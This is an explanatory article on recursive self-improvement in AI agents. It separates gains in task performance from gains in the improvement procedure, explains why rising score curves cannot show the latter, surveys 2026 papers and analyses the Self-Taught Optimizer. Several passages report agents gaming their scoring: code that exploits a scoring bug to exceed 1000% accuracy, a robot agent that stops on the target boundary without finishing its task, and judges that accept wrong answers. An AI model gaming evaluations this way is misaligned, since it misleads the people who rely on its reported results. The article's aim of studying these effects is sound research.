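# Do current AI agents improve their own improvement procedure, or only their task performance?

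## How does getting better at tasks differ from getting better at improving?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system changes itself in ways that make it better at making further changes. Since about 2023, researchers have built agents that rewrite their own code and others that produce their own training data, and these agents' scores on standard tests have often risen. A rising score can mean that an agent has become better at its tasks or better at making improvements. Forecasts of runaway growth in machine intelligence depend on the ability to make improvements, and an agent can get much better at its tasks without gaining any of that ability.

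### The parts of a self-improving agent

A language model is a neural network that produces text or program code. Its abilities depend on its weights, the learned numbers inside it, which only training changes. By itself, a model only responds to the input it is sent. To make it an agent, engineers surround it with an ordinary program, called the scaffold or harness, that sets its instructions (the prompts), connects it to tools such as a file editor, keeps a memory of earlier steps and determines when to call the model again. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. Both can be changed, but retraining the weights is slow and expensive, while editing the scaffold is quick and easy to reverse. Most of the well-known self-editing agents leave their weights unchanged.

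An agent that fixes software bugs receives a bug report and the faulty program's code. The language model inside it reads the relevant files, writes a correction and submits it. A second program, which also calls a language model, reads the records of failed attempts and edits the agent's scaffold. For example, if the agent never runs the project's own tests before it submits, the second program can add an instruction to run them. The bug fixer is the task agent, the part whose work is scored. The program that edits it is the improver, which papers also call the meta agent or the outer-loop agent. In some systems a single program does both jobs.

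### Three claims of rising strength

Write S for the system, M for the improver and u(S) for the score of S on some test. One round of improvement turns S into the next system:

S′ = M(S)

Suppose the test holds 100 bugs and the original agent, S₀, fixes 20 of them. The improver works on the agent for three nights, with the same amount of compute each night, and the number of bugs fixed rises to 30, then 36, then 39. Each increase is a *first-order gain*, a rise in performance on tasks, written as u(M(S)) > u(S). The improver itself does not change over the three nights.

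Now suppose that M gives way to an edited version, M′, which reads the whole record of each failure where M read only the last few lines. M′ receives a fresh copy of S₀ and one night, and it produces an agent that fixes 38 bugs where M had reached 30. This is a *second-order gain*, a rise in how much an improver achieves from a given start with a given budget:

u(M′(S)) > u(M(S)), for the same S and the same budget

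After three nights M's agent is still better, 39 bugs against 38, but M is still the worse improver. A final score depends on the starting point and the amount of work as well as the quality of the improver, which is why the definition calls for a same-start comparison, with both improvers working on copies of one system. The size of the gains is no better a guide to the improver's quality. In the example the gains shrink from ten bugs to six to three while M stays constant, presumably because the easy bugs go first, and an improver that was getting better could show the same shrinking gains for the same reason. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on software skills for robots and similar agents, makes the general point that a higher final score alone does not show that a process improved itself.

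*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review centred on robots, makes the same distinction under different names. In its notation, P is a learning procedure, L₀ is a common starting learner and J is the learner's measured success. *Behavioral improvement* means the learner acts better, J(L′) > J(L). *Procedure improvement* means a revised procedure teaches the same starting learner better than the old one did, given matched resources, J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)). The review adds that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without any recursion.

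The strongest claim is *compounding*, in which second-order gains feed further ones, so that successive rounds using equal resources bring gains that do not shrink. One better improver is not enough for this. An improver can start reading the whole failure record, for example, but it can make that change only once, and M′ may have nothing comparable to offer for its own next version. Luo and colleagues therefore speak of recursion only if the improved improver helps to produce its own next version, and that version beats both its parent and a version revised without the knowledge that the parent had gained. If a human engineer wrote M′, the second-order gain is real, but it came from the engineer's growing skill rather than from the system.

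*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) states the same requirement in terms of work. A successor shows "recursive gain" over the system that produced it when it can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work, or a greater one with the same resources. The paper calls this recursive improvement only if it holds over several generations. It also warns against counting an easier path to a fixed score as recursive gain. An agent that already fixes 39 bugs will reach 45 more easily than one that fixes 20, but fixing ten more may take it as much work as before, or more.

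### Why an intelligence explosion requires more than better scores

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for runaway machine intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

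In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument as follows. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the machine, it is one of the machines that humans can design. It can therefore design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each successor.

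Every link in this chain depends on the ability to design. Good's machine has that ability by definition because it surpasses people at everything, but the bug-fixing agent that went from 20 to 39 is not guaranteed to have it. If the improvement procedure M never changes, progress lasts only as long as M can find faults it can repair, and making the agent better at fixing bugs does not prolong that progress. First-order gains of any size therefore do not supply the chain's second link. A single second-order gain does, but the argument requires that step to repeat.

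The size of the gain from each round of improvement also matters. Chalmers's reasoning depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He concedes that the thesis could fail. A 10% increase might yield only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation would still be a better improver than the last, but intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point. David Thorstad, another philosopher, finds the support for the thesis weak. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his reply, the transistor count of the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and the evidence suggests that intelligence grew less than proportionally. This is direct evidence about the returns on hardware, but only indirect evidence about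 the returns on intelligence.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three levels of change a program can make to itself, and researchers still use its terms. Self-modification changes a program's code without making the program better, as when a computer virus disguises itself. Weak self-improvement tunes a program towards a known goal. For example, genetic algorithms breed and select variants of a solution, typically with large early gains followed by smaller and rarer ones. Strong or recursive self-improvement requires that the system "gets better at getting better". A system that buys more memory does not meet this definition, because it runs better but is no better at improving itself, whereas one that engineers a faster type of memory would.

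His most useful example is a program that optimises other programs for speed and then takes its own source code as input. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more the gain falls to zero. The later versions run faster, but they apply only the techniques the human author put in. Self-editing is therefore weak evidence that a system has become better at making improvements.

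Yampolskiy's strong level combines two separate claims. He requires each new version to be better than the original at optimising future versions, which is a second-order gain. He also expects a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns and make larger improvements over time, which is compounding. An experiment could find one without the other. In 2015 he knew of no working example of either. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) restated his levels in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, placed the boundary at whether the improvement mechanism itself has improved, and concluded that no deployed system had convincingly crossed it. They describe the strong level as the start of a potentially unbounded feedback loop, so their conclusion is compatible with modest second-order gains in the laboratory.

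### From proof to testing

The Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in *Gödel Machines* (2003), is a pure example of a system designed to improve its own improver. It starts as a program with one part that deals with the outside world and another that searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the resources that computing uses, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a rewrite of the program and a proof that making it now brings higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

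The rule accounts for better rewrites that might be found later, because a proof that the present rewrite is worth making must show that it beats leaving the code alone and continuing to search. From this, Schmidhuber proves that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal relative to the axioms and the available resources. But requiring a proof is a severe limitation. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine can never make some useful rewrites. It must also pass over every rewrite whose proof it cannot finish with its limited time and memory.

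A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Today's agents, as *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) puts it, "relax that proof into empirical validation". They edit their scaffold, test the new version and keep whichever variant scores higher. This is practical, but it changes which edits survive. The Gödel machine's utility covers its whole future, so it can accept a rewrite that only speeds up the search for later rewrites. A test score covers only present performance, so an edit that makes an agent better at improving itself but no better at fixing bugs gains no points. An edit that adds a few points survives even if it damages the agent's capacity for later improvement. The Huxley Gödel Machine, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, tries to correct for this by estimating the long-term prospects of an agent's whole line of descendants.

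### Two routes to a better improver

Designers can aim for a second-order gain by editing the improver M directly. They treat M as another piece of code to improve and judge it by what it produces, so M's score is u(M(S)). An early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), applied a code-improving program to its own source code. Hyperagents, a more recent system, combines a task agent with a meta agent and allows both to be edited. Direct editing has the right target, but each trial takes a lot of work because the improver must complete a full round of improvement before it can be scored, and a good score from one round may be due to luck.

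The other route relies on an agent's skill at fixing other people's programs carrying over to fixing its own. A bug-fixing agent edits code, and its own scaffold is code, so its designers can drop the separate improver and let the agent modify itself, giving S′ = S(S). If the skill does carry over, an agent that scores higher on bug fixing is also a better improver, and one easily run test measures both abilities. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a family of coding agents that modify themselves and are evaluated with executable tests, follows this plan.

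Getting better at tasks makes an agent better at improving itself only to the extent that the skill carries over. Ren and colleagues separate object-level skills, which act on the task, from meta-level skills, which act on the agent's own configuration. Relying on carry-over assumes that training the first also trains the second, which is reasonable for a coding agent but would look hopeless for one that writes poems. Even for a coding agent, the two skills differ. A bug report describes a symptom and often where it appears, while an agent that edits its own scaffold must first work out which of its habits is holding it back. An edit that teaches the agent the quirks of a particular set of bugs will raise its score without improving its self-editing. The agent may also be unable to change part of the improver, since *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that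 self-modifying systems may still rely on a fixed procedure for generating and evaluating their modifications.

### What researchers mean by "recursive"

Researchers use the word "recursive" for all three claims, and two surveys from October 2026 define recursive self-improvement differently. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, count a system as recursively self-improving when it modifies itself, keeps the changes and uses the updated system both for later tasks and for further modifications. The bug fixer and its improver, treated as a single system, meet that definition even if M never changes. Luo and colleagues require the system to improve the process by which it improves, and the same pair fails their tests.

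The term is used even more broadly outside these surveys. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) applies it to a language model that repeatedly reads its answer to a question and writes a better one, which is a first-order gain on a single question. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it for AI that speeds up its own research and development, with each improved system speeding it up further, so the gains compound. Most of the work falls at the loose end of the scale. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study "bounded self-refinement", their term for a system improving against a fixed, external standard.

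## What experiment would show that an improver has improved?

To show that an improver has improved, an experiment must compare versions of the improver starting from the same agent. An ordinary run of a self-improving agent doesn't provide this comparison, because each version of the improver works only on the agent from its own round.

### Why a rising score curve leaves the question open

Suppose an agent scores 40 points on some test. Its improver raises the score to 50 and, in the same round, rewrites itself. In the next round the rewritten improver raises the score from 50 to 56. The agent has become better at the test, but the curve does not reveal which improver is better. The old one added ten points and the new one six, but the old one had the easier job, with a weaker agent to work on. Each improver has met only one of the two agents:

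| Starting agent | Score after a round with the old improver | Score after a round with the new improver |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 50 | no data |
| 50 points | no data | 56 |

To fill the gap in the second row, an experimenter gives the old and rewritten improvers separate copies of the 50-point agent and the same budget. Suppose the rewritten improver raises its copy to 56. If the old improver also reaches 56, there is no second-order gain from that start. If it reaches only 53, the second-order gain is 3 points. If it reaches 58, the rewrite made the improver worse, even though the scores kept rising.

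More rounds of the same run would not show whether the improver has improved. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls this the diagonal problem, because a run fills only the diagonal cells of a table that pairs agents with improvers. Its Proposition 3 covers any system in which the agent's state, including its history, determines which improver works on it. For each state, the data then contain the results of only one improver. A better improver might have done far more with that agent, or every improver might have done equally well. Both possibilities fit the data exactly, however many runs researchers add and wherever those runs begin.

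Chen and colleagues give an example with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If a researcher tests the old improver on A and the new one on B, the gain grows by 0.7, though the two improvers are equally good. Matching the agents' scores does not prevent this mistake, so both improvers need to be tested on identical copies of the same agent.

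The proof assumes that the improver is a separate module that can work on any agent, and that the agent's state exactly determines the improver. In practice, chance can produce different improvers for the same state, so a set of runs can contain some of the missing comparisons. Researchers can also create these comparisons by randomly assigning improvers to agents. But most self-editing agents change their improver only through their own retained edits, which comes close to meeting the second assumption.

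### Setting up a same-start comparison

The 3-point gain in the example was measured from one starting agent. With the 40-point agent, the new improver might do no better than the old one, because the agent's faults are so obvious that any improver would find them. The experimenter therefore has to state whether the gain is for one starting agent or an average over several.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes a common-data test, in which both improvers receive the same records, from an interactive test, in which each gathers its own records under equal limits. With common data, any difference comes from how the improvers use the records. An interactive test also measures how well they gather records, but an improver can then win because it happened to collect a more favourable batch. A revised improver may also work only with the agent that developed alongside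 it. If it does badly with a different agent, the cause may be a poor fit, such as a difference in the robots' sensors, which would not prove that the revision was bad in its own setting.

Whether an improver has improved also depends on how success is measured. Suppose both improvers take the 50-point agent to 56, but the new one gets there in half the time. Comparing only their final scores would miss the gain in speed. Researchers can compare final scores at a fixed budget, the area under the learning curve, or the time or compute needed to reach a set score, and these measures can give different results. Hyperagents uses a fixed-budget measure, imp@k, which records how much an improver raises a given starting agent's score in k steps.

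Sometimes an improver changes by accumulating knowledge rather than by rewriting its code. For that case, Luo and colleagues propose giving the improver the same history of failures twice, once with its earlier knowledge and once with its later, and comparing the learning procedures it writes.

An unchanged copy of the agent is also a useful control. *Third Eye* (2026), a study of repeated updates to language models, compared a rule for choosing which updates to accept with keeping the parent model. In the 32-run comparison, the rule ended 0.27 percentage points lower, with an interval from −0.80 to 0.21, so it had no demonstrated advantage over making no updates. An update rule can outperform accepting every update and still fail to outperform the unchanged model.

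A same-start comparison is stricter than the check a system applies before adopting a new improver. *Improve How You Improve* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes RPSI-Nav, a robot navigation system that edits both its search program and the rules for diagnosing and repairing that program. It adopts revised rules only if they produce a repair that passes a short trial. The trial keeps out broken rules, but revised rules can pass without being better than the old ones. On one navigation benchmark, RPSI-Nav had a success rate of 63.14%, compared with 54.20% for OneMap, the system it builds on. That gain reflects the whole system, including its memory and repaired search program, so it does not show how much the revised rules contributed.

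### What the weaker comparisons can establish

Some studies start both improvers from the same agent but do not match or do not report their budgets. A better result for the new improver then shows that it can produce a better successor from that start, but not that it would still do better with the old improver's budget. If the new improver in the example took twice as long to reach 56, the old one might also have reached 56 in that time.

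Another common design compares an evolving improver with a frozen one over a whole run. Both runs start with the same agent and the same improver, but in one of them the improver never changes. Suppose the agent scores 40, 50, 56, 59 in the evolving run and 40, 50, 53, 55 in the frozen run. Letting the improver change added 4 points, which is useful to know when deciding whether to build such a system. But after the first round the two improvers work on different agents, even though both agents score 50. All 4 points may come from one good early edit, and the last improver could be worse than the one before it.

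*SelfSearch* (2026) contains a test of this kind. Its agents edit their own code over several generations and are then tested on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software. In the frozen version, the initial agent made every edit, but the edited agents still passed from one generation to the next. Freezing the improver lowered the average success rate by 1.7 percentage points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model, though in one GPT lineage the frozen improver did slightly better. Denying the agents the records of earlier rounds lowered success by about as much (2.1 and 2.9 points), so access to those records mattered about as much as letting the improver change. The losses are small, and they don't show whether any later improver beats the initial one from the same starting point.

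Researchers can also transfer an improver to a new field. For example, they might have an improver developed on software bugs improve an agent that marks mathematical proofs. If the original improver also gets a copy of that agent and an equal budget, this is a same-start comparison in which edits that suit only software bugs cannot help. The design fails when researchers transfer other parts of the system along with the improver. Chen and colleagues found this problem in the transfer experiment of Hyperagents, which moves the task agent together with the meta agent. In SwarmRSI, a system of scientific agents, the research notes that carry over to new tasks include pieces of earlier solutions. Either could give the new improver a head start. A failed transfer is also hard to interpret, because the improver may have improved only in its own field.

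### Rival explanations for a better result

More compute, lucky selection, a repaired output format, a newer language model and overfitting can each raise a score without any gain in the ability to improve. Starting from identical agents does not rule out any of these causes.

Improvers with the same spending limit can spend very different amounts. *RSIGym* (2026) is an environment in which AI research agents try to improve a smaller language model, and every agent had a limit of $500 per run. Over five runs, one agent spent $161.73 in total and another $2,083.50. A test that equalises the limit can therefore give a different answer from one that equalises actual spending. Researchers cannot correct for this afterwards by subtracting a fixed effect of extra money, because the effect varies. When two of the agents got $1,000 per run on two benchmarks, three of the four results rose, two of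 them by less than 0.03. The number of proposals is a poor substitute for cost, since one proposal may use many more tokens than another. The experiment also needs to rule out that the original system would do as well if it spent the same money on more attempts and kept the best one.

Lucky selection arises because test scores are noisy and self-improving systems keep whatever scores highest. Chen and colleagues calculate that if every proposed change is worthless and the errors in the scores are independent, a system that tries 99 changes will accept 4.2 of them on average, and its reported score will rise by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. If that standard deviation is 3 points, the reported score rises by about 7.5 points with no real improvement. Real errors are correlated because every version takes the same test, so this figure is a reference point, not a prediction.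 The effect also occurs in practice. In Athanor, a system for automated training research that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the best candidates' first scores were higher than the average of their later scores in 19 of 23 cases.

Self-improving models do not appear to check whether an apparent improvement is due to chance. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), language models wrote 631 notes explaining their changes, their evaluations or their decisions to stop. In these notes, the models never allowed for the possibility that a difference between two versions was due to chance, and no model repeated a test to check. One remedy is the REUSE procedure in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which tests each candidate against the current version on the same tasks and spreads a single allowance for false acceptances across all the comparisons a run might make. Chen and colleagues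 report that the share of false acceptances in live experiments was as high as 20.7% under existing methods and zero under REUSE.

Noise also affects the final comparison between improvers. Suppose the test in the worked example has 100 tasks and the agent has a 50% chance of solving each. A single score then has a standard deviation of 5 points, more than the 3-point gain. Each improver would need about 22 independent runs before 3 points equaled twice the standard error of the difference. That estimate covers only scoring noise, and two runs of the same improver can also produce agents of different quality. The ignition test in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a same-start comparison with three runs per improver, was inconclusive.

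Fixing an output format can produce a large gain that will not recur. Coding agents often submit a patch, a file listing the changes to make, and a language model may wrap it in extra text that the receiving tool rejects. Once the tool accepts the wrapper, correct patches that used to fail will pass, although the agent is no better at finding bugs. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), one line of agents began with an edit that added support for patch wrappers, and its two successors refined that edit. If the repair is in the task agent, the gain is first-order. If it is in the improver, whose own edits used to fail for the same reason, the second-order gain is real, but there is only one such fault to fix. An experiment can separate this gain from better judgement about what to change by starting both improvers from an agent with no format faults and repairing the old improver's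 output as well.

A newer language model can change the result even if the improver's code stays the same. In *RSIGym*, research agents running on Sol 6.1 scored 0.3321 on an index of improvement, while those running on the older Sol 6 scored 0.2079 with the same spending limit. The newer model sometimes did worse: Opus 5.5 scored 0.4528 and Opus 5 scored 0.4809. Both improvers therefore need to call the same model, and the result may hold only for that model.

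Overfitting occurs when repeated selection on one set of tasks favours changes that suit those tasks and little else. Chen and colleagues report that the Mendel Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent, raised its score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks used for selection, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out tests. Most of the improvement therefore did not carry over. *RecurSciBench* (2026) compared the initial and evolved versions of four research-agent systems on 20 test tasks from four scientific domains. Overall changes ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%. Half of the 24 evolved versions got worse overall, and every one of them got worse on at least 8 of the 20 tasks. One system improved in all six of its evolved versions and another declined in all six, so the outcome depended heavily on the system. Overfitting is a greater danger for an improver, because its own rules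 may come to suit the kinds of fault that the selection tasks happen to contain.

Held-out tasks don't protect against false gains if the grader shares the bias of the judge that guided selection. In a self-play experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, the pass rate from a model's own judge rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while the share of exactly correct answers stayed at 0.20. Judges built on other companies' models also accepted many of the errors. Executable tests or expert labels are safer where they exist, but an agent can exploit them too. In a robotics study, an agent learned to stop on the boundary that counted as reaching the target, and after 123 rounds of accepted changes it had never completed the task.

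### How often researchers run the test

Chen and colleagues set out to measure how well published evidence matches researchers' claims. On 17 October 2026 they searched arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement", or a close variant, in the title or abstract. They found 173, of which 106 had appeared since 1 September. A paper qualified if it presented a working loop that proposed and kept changes to an AI system, reported an experiment and claimed an improvement. Loops that failed still counted. The team read 124 papers in full and kept 114. Their main counts cover the 90 papers in which researchers describe their own system as recursively self-improving.

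Chen and colleagues recorded 30 items for each paper, including its claims, the tasks used for selection, the grader and any comparison between improvers. A language-model assistant proposed the codes and cited a supporting passage for each. A human coder then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's codes. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing who had produced which code, and sided with the human in 174 of them. For the comparisons between improvers, a separate coder who had not seen the earlier codes assessed 43 works that claimed a better improver or seemed to test one, and the final counts use that coder's judgements instead of the assistant's. The two sets of codes agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases. The team then tightened one rule to require that a same-start comparison use identical copies of everything except the improver,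 which removed SwarmRSI and Hyperagents from that category.

Of the 90 papers, 26 claim a better improver. Twenty-three of the 26 report a relevant comparison, and the new system does better in 22 of those. Only four of the 26 (15%, 95% interval 6% to 34%) compare an older and a newer improver from the same starting point with matched budgets.

| Comparison reported by the 26 studies | Studies | Of which with matched budgets |
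|---|---|---|
| Older and newer improver from the same start | 7 | 4 |
| Evolving and frozen improver over a run | 7 | 5 |
| Another comparison | 9 | 5 |
| None | 3 | – |

In some of the nine other comparisons, researchers froze a different component, such as the system's evaluator or its model of the environment. In others, they tested the system against an unrelated method. These comparisons can show that adapting a component helps, or that one method beats another, but they do not compare two versions of an improver.

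Of the four matched tests, the Self-Taught Optimizer's gave mixed results, while those of MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS favoured the newer improver. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave MetaRSI's original and updated improvers copies of the same released system. Sivia, which learns to draw, gave its initial and learned updaters the same starting skill. MASS used one model as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Its scores from model judges rose, but its scores on two benchmarks with executable tests fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1, so it is weak evidence of a better system, let alone a better improver.

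The 22 favourable results out of 23 do not show how often such tests succeed, because researchers whose test goes badly are less likely to claim a better improver, and the 26 papers include only those that make that claim. For example, the agents in the inconclusive ignition test went through a matched same-start comparison, but the paper does not claim a better improver, so its result is not among the 23.

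The same pattern appears in better-known work. Chen and colleagues also coded 20 systems that another survey had chosen as representative, only two of which were in their own search. Eight claim a better improver, and seven of those report an improver-related comparison with matched budgets, but only the Self-Taught Optimizer compares an older improver with a newer one from the same start. In robotics, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, require each updated procedure to beat its predecessor from the same start on a test that the procedure cannot read or change. They found no robot system in the literature that meets their definition.

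Other safeguards are often missing too. Among the 90 papers, 60% evaluate on tasks that played no part in selection, 37% compare against a non-recursive alternative with the same budget, and 19% include a control that estimates the gain from selection alone. Only 22% run the whole loop at least twice and evaluate the results beyond the development tasks. These figures may be too high, because 41% of papers in the sample that humans checked used tasks untouched by selection, compared with 64% of the papers the assistant coded.

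Chen and colleagues list several limits. Their search finds only papers that use the phrase, so it misses similar work under other names. The codes record what a paper reports, which may be less than its researchers did. No human checked most of the codes one by one, a single reader settled the disagreements, and nobody repeated the initial screening. The separate coding of improver comparisons covered only papers that claimed a better improver or were already recorded as having such a comparison, so tests in other papers could have been missed. With only 26 papers in the central group, a few changes of judgement would move the percentages noticeably. Most of the 26 papers lack the experiment that could show whether the improver improved, and Chen and colleagues do not conclude that current systems fail to improve their improvers.

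## What did the Self-Taught Optimizer improve when it rewrote itself?

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), that uses a language model to improve other programs, then had it work on its own code. They report that the rewritten versions improved other programs more than the original did, but they do not show that those versions were also better at rewriting themselves. STOP's same-start test gave mixed results.

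### How the loop works

An improver in STOP is a Python program with three inputs: a solution s, which is a piece of code that does some job, perhaps badly; a utility function u, which runs a solution and returns a score; and access to a language model L. It returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The improver does well if u(s′) is much higher than u(s). It can run u to score its attempts, and it also receives a text description of u, essentially the scoring code, which it can include in its requests to the model. The description includes limits such as the allowed running time. When the researchers replaced the code with a plain English description, the model made fewer non-trivial improvements.

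The researchers wrote the seed improver, I₀, by hand. It gives the model the current solution and a description of the score, prompts it for a better solution that is as creative as the limits allow, scores the answers and returns the best one. They kept it this simple partly to save tokens and partly because GPT-4 gave more novel proposals with this prompt than with the others they tried.

To work on its own code, an improver needs a score for improvers. STOP's meta-utility û provides one:

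û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

Each task in the set D pairs a utility function with a starting solution. To score an improver, the program gives it every starting solution, lets it work, and averages the scores of the solutions it returns. If there are three tasks and the returned solutions score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the improver's meta-utility is 0.7. The rewriting step is then

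I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

The same program appears twice on the right-hand side, as the code that runs and as the text to improve. In the first round, the seed prompts GPT-4 to improve the seed's source code. The seed then runs each proposed improver on the tasks in D and returns the one with the highest average score. That program becomes I₁, which does the same to its own code in the next round.

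In the earlier bug-fixing example, each night's work gave the improver a better bug fixer to start from. STOP instead discards the improved task solutions and passes only the improver to the next round. Every version therefore starts from the same solutions, with the same limits on model calls, answers per call and scoring runs. STOP thus avoids the diagonal problem when it measures how well improvers work on other programs, and a rise in û on fresh tasks is a second-order gain.

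The drawback of editing an improver directly is the number of model calls it takes. The experiment below used about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round in each run, so four rounds would take about 12,000. Zelikman and colleagues consider this worthwhile if people reuse the finished improver on many problems.

### The parity experiment

The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A hidden rule picks out some of the positions in a string of ten zeros and ones, and the string's label is 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd. A solver sees 100 labelled strings, a few with the wrong label, and must predict the labels of 20 new ones. Random guessing gets half of them right. The rule is easy to recover by linear algebra if every label is correct. When some labels are wrong, researchers conjecture that no efficient method exists for long strings, but ten-bit strings allow only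 1,024 possible rules, so this version is tractable. The Self-Taught Optimizer researchers chose the puzzle because it is quick to score and its solutions are less widely available online than those to better-known problems.

The utility was a solution's average accuracy on 20 instances of the puzzle, and the starting solution was a simple random-sampling program. Because the model's answers vary, D contained five identical copies of this task. The researchers then scored each improver on 50 instances that were not used to select it. Over five independent runs with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the mean held-out score rose over the first one to three rounds, though scores in individual runs did not always rise from one round to the next.

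Zelikman and colleagues also report two baselines, each over ten runs. One made a single attempt with step-by-step reasoning and never checked its score. It averaged 57.7% over the runs without errors and 49.6% over all runs. The other, a hand-written greedy improver, made as many attempts as the limits allowed, kept the best, and repeated the process until its budget ran out. It scored 64.2%, about three points more than the seed, which scored about 61% with GPT-4. A self-rewritten improver therefore has to beat 64% to show that self-modification achieved more than an obvious hand-written loop.

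During self-improvement the model sees only the improver's code and a generic description of the meta-utility, so it cannot write tricks for parity into the improver. Selection can still favour improvers that happen to suit this puzzle. With an early version of the score, some generated code got an accuracy of over 1000% by returning its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. The scoring code probably compared every prediction with every label, making 400 comparisons for 20 strings, and divided the number of matches by 20.

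Rewriting made the improver worse with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. In 25 runs with each model, the mean score fell over the rounds, and only three of the GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 had started higher than GPT-4, at 65%, mainly because GPT-4 tended to write elaborate solutions that ran out of time, such as training a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. Mixtral's decline was gentler, partly because many of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

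The update rule adopts whatever the current improver returns without checking that the new version is better than the old one, so performance can decline. It also keeps no older versions to go back to. Some GPT-3.5 runs settled on an improver that returned its input unchanged, which ended further progress.

### Transfer to other problems

The researchers then took one improver produced by four rounds of self-improvement on noisy parity and tested it, unchanged, on five other problems. String grid distance comes from a programming competition. Quadratic assignment places facilities at locations to keep transport costs low, and this version adds preferences about which facility goes where. A 3-SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of three-part conditions, and a Maxcut solver divides a network into two groups so that the links between them have the greatest possible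 total weight. The last problem is parity without noise.

| Problem | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the self-improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The self-improved version outscored the original on all five problems, by 1.5 to 53.9 points. Both improvers started from the same solutions, and none of the five problems influenced the self-improved version's design. However, the researchers picked this version because it had done well on parity. That choice does not inflate its scores on the five problems, since none of them guided it, but it means the table shows a good run of STOP rather than a typical one. The table also gives no margins of error.

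The selected program, printed in Zelikman and colleagues' paper, is simpler than the results might suggest. It prompts the model for three batches of solutions at three temperatures, a setting that controls how varied the model's answers are, and returns the best solution. The seed program requests only one batch. All three batches start from the original solution, so none builds on an earlier success. The code also recalculates the temperatures, but this has no effect because the loop has already fixed its three values.

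Much of the gain may therefore come from using more of the same budget. The scoring of 3-SAT probably increased that advantage. The scoring code shown to the model gives a solution zero for the whole test if it takes more than 10 milliseconds on any one formula, so a few extra attempts can turn a zero into a high score. On noisy parity, the greedy baseline shows how well a simple program does when it uses its full budget. The transfer table has no such baseline, so it doesn't show whether the gains came from a better search or a longer one.

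Theory doesn't settle how far such gains should carry over either. Zelikman and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average score on n randomly drawn tasks lies within

ε = √((l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n)

of the expected score on new tasks from the same source, for every improver of up to l characters from an alphabet of size |Σ|. For a program of 1,000 characters, an alphabet of 100 symbols and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would take about 460,000 tasks. The parity experiment used five copies of one task. The evidence for transfer is therefore the table itself.

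### What the model proposed

GPT-4 mostly proposed known search methods. Beam search, the most common, keeps a short list of the best attempts so far and develops each of them further. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape dead ends, and does so less often as the search goes on. Other proposals chose which attempt to develop the way a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds, or improved a program one function at a time. Some of these ideas resemble scaffolds that researchers published after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. Tree of Thoughts, for example, explores several branches of reasoning and expands the promising ones.

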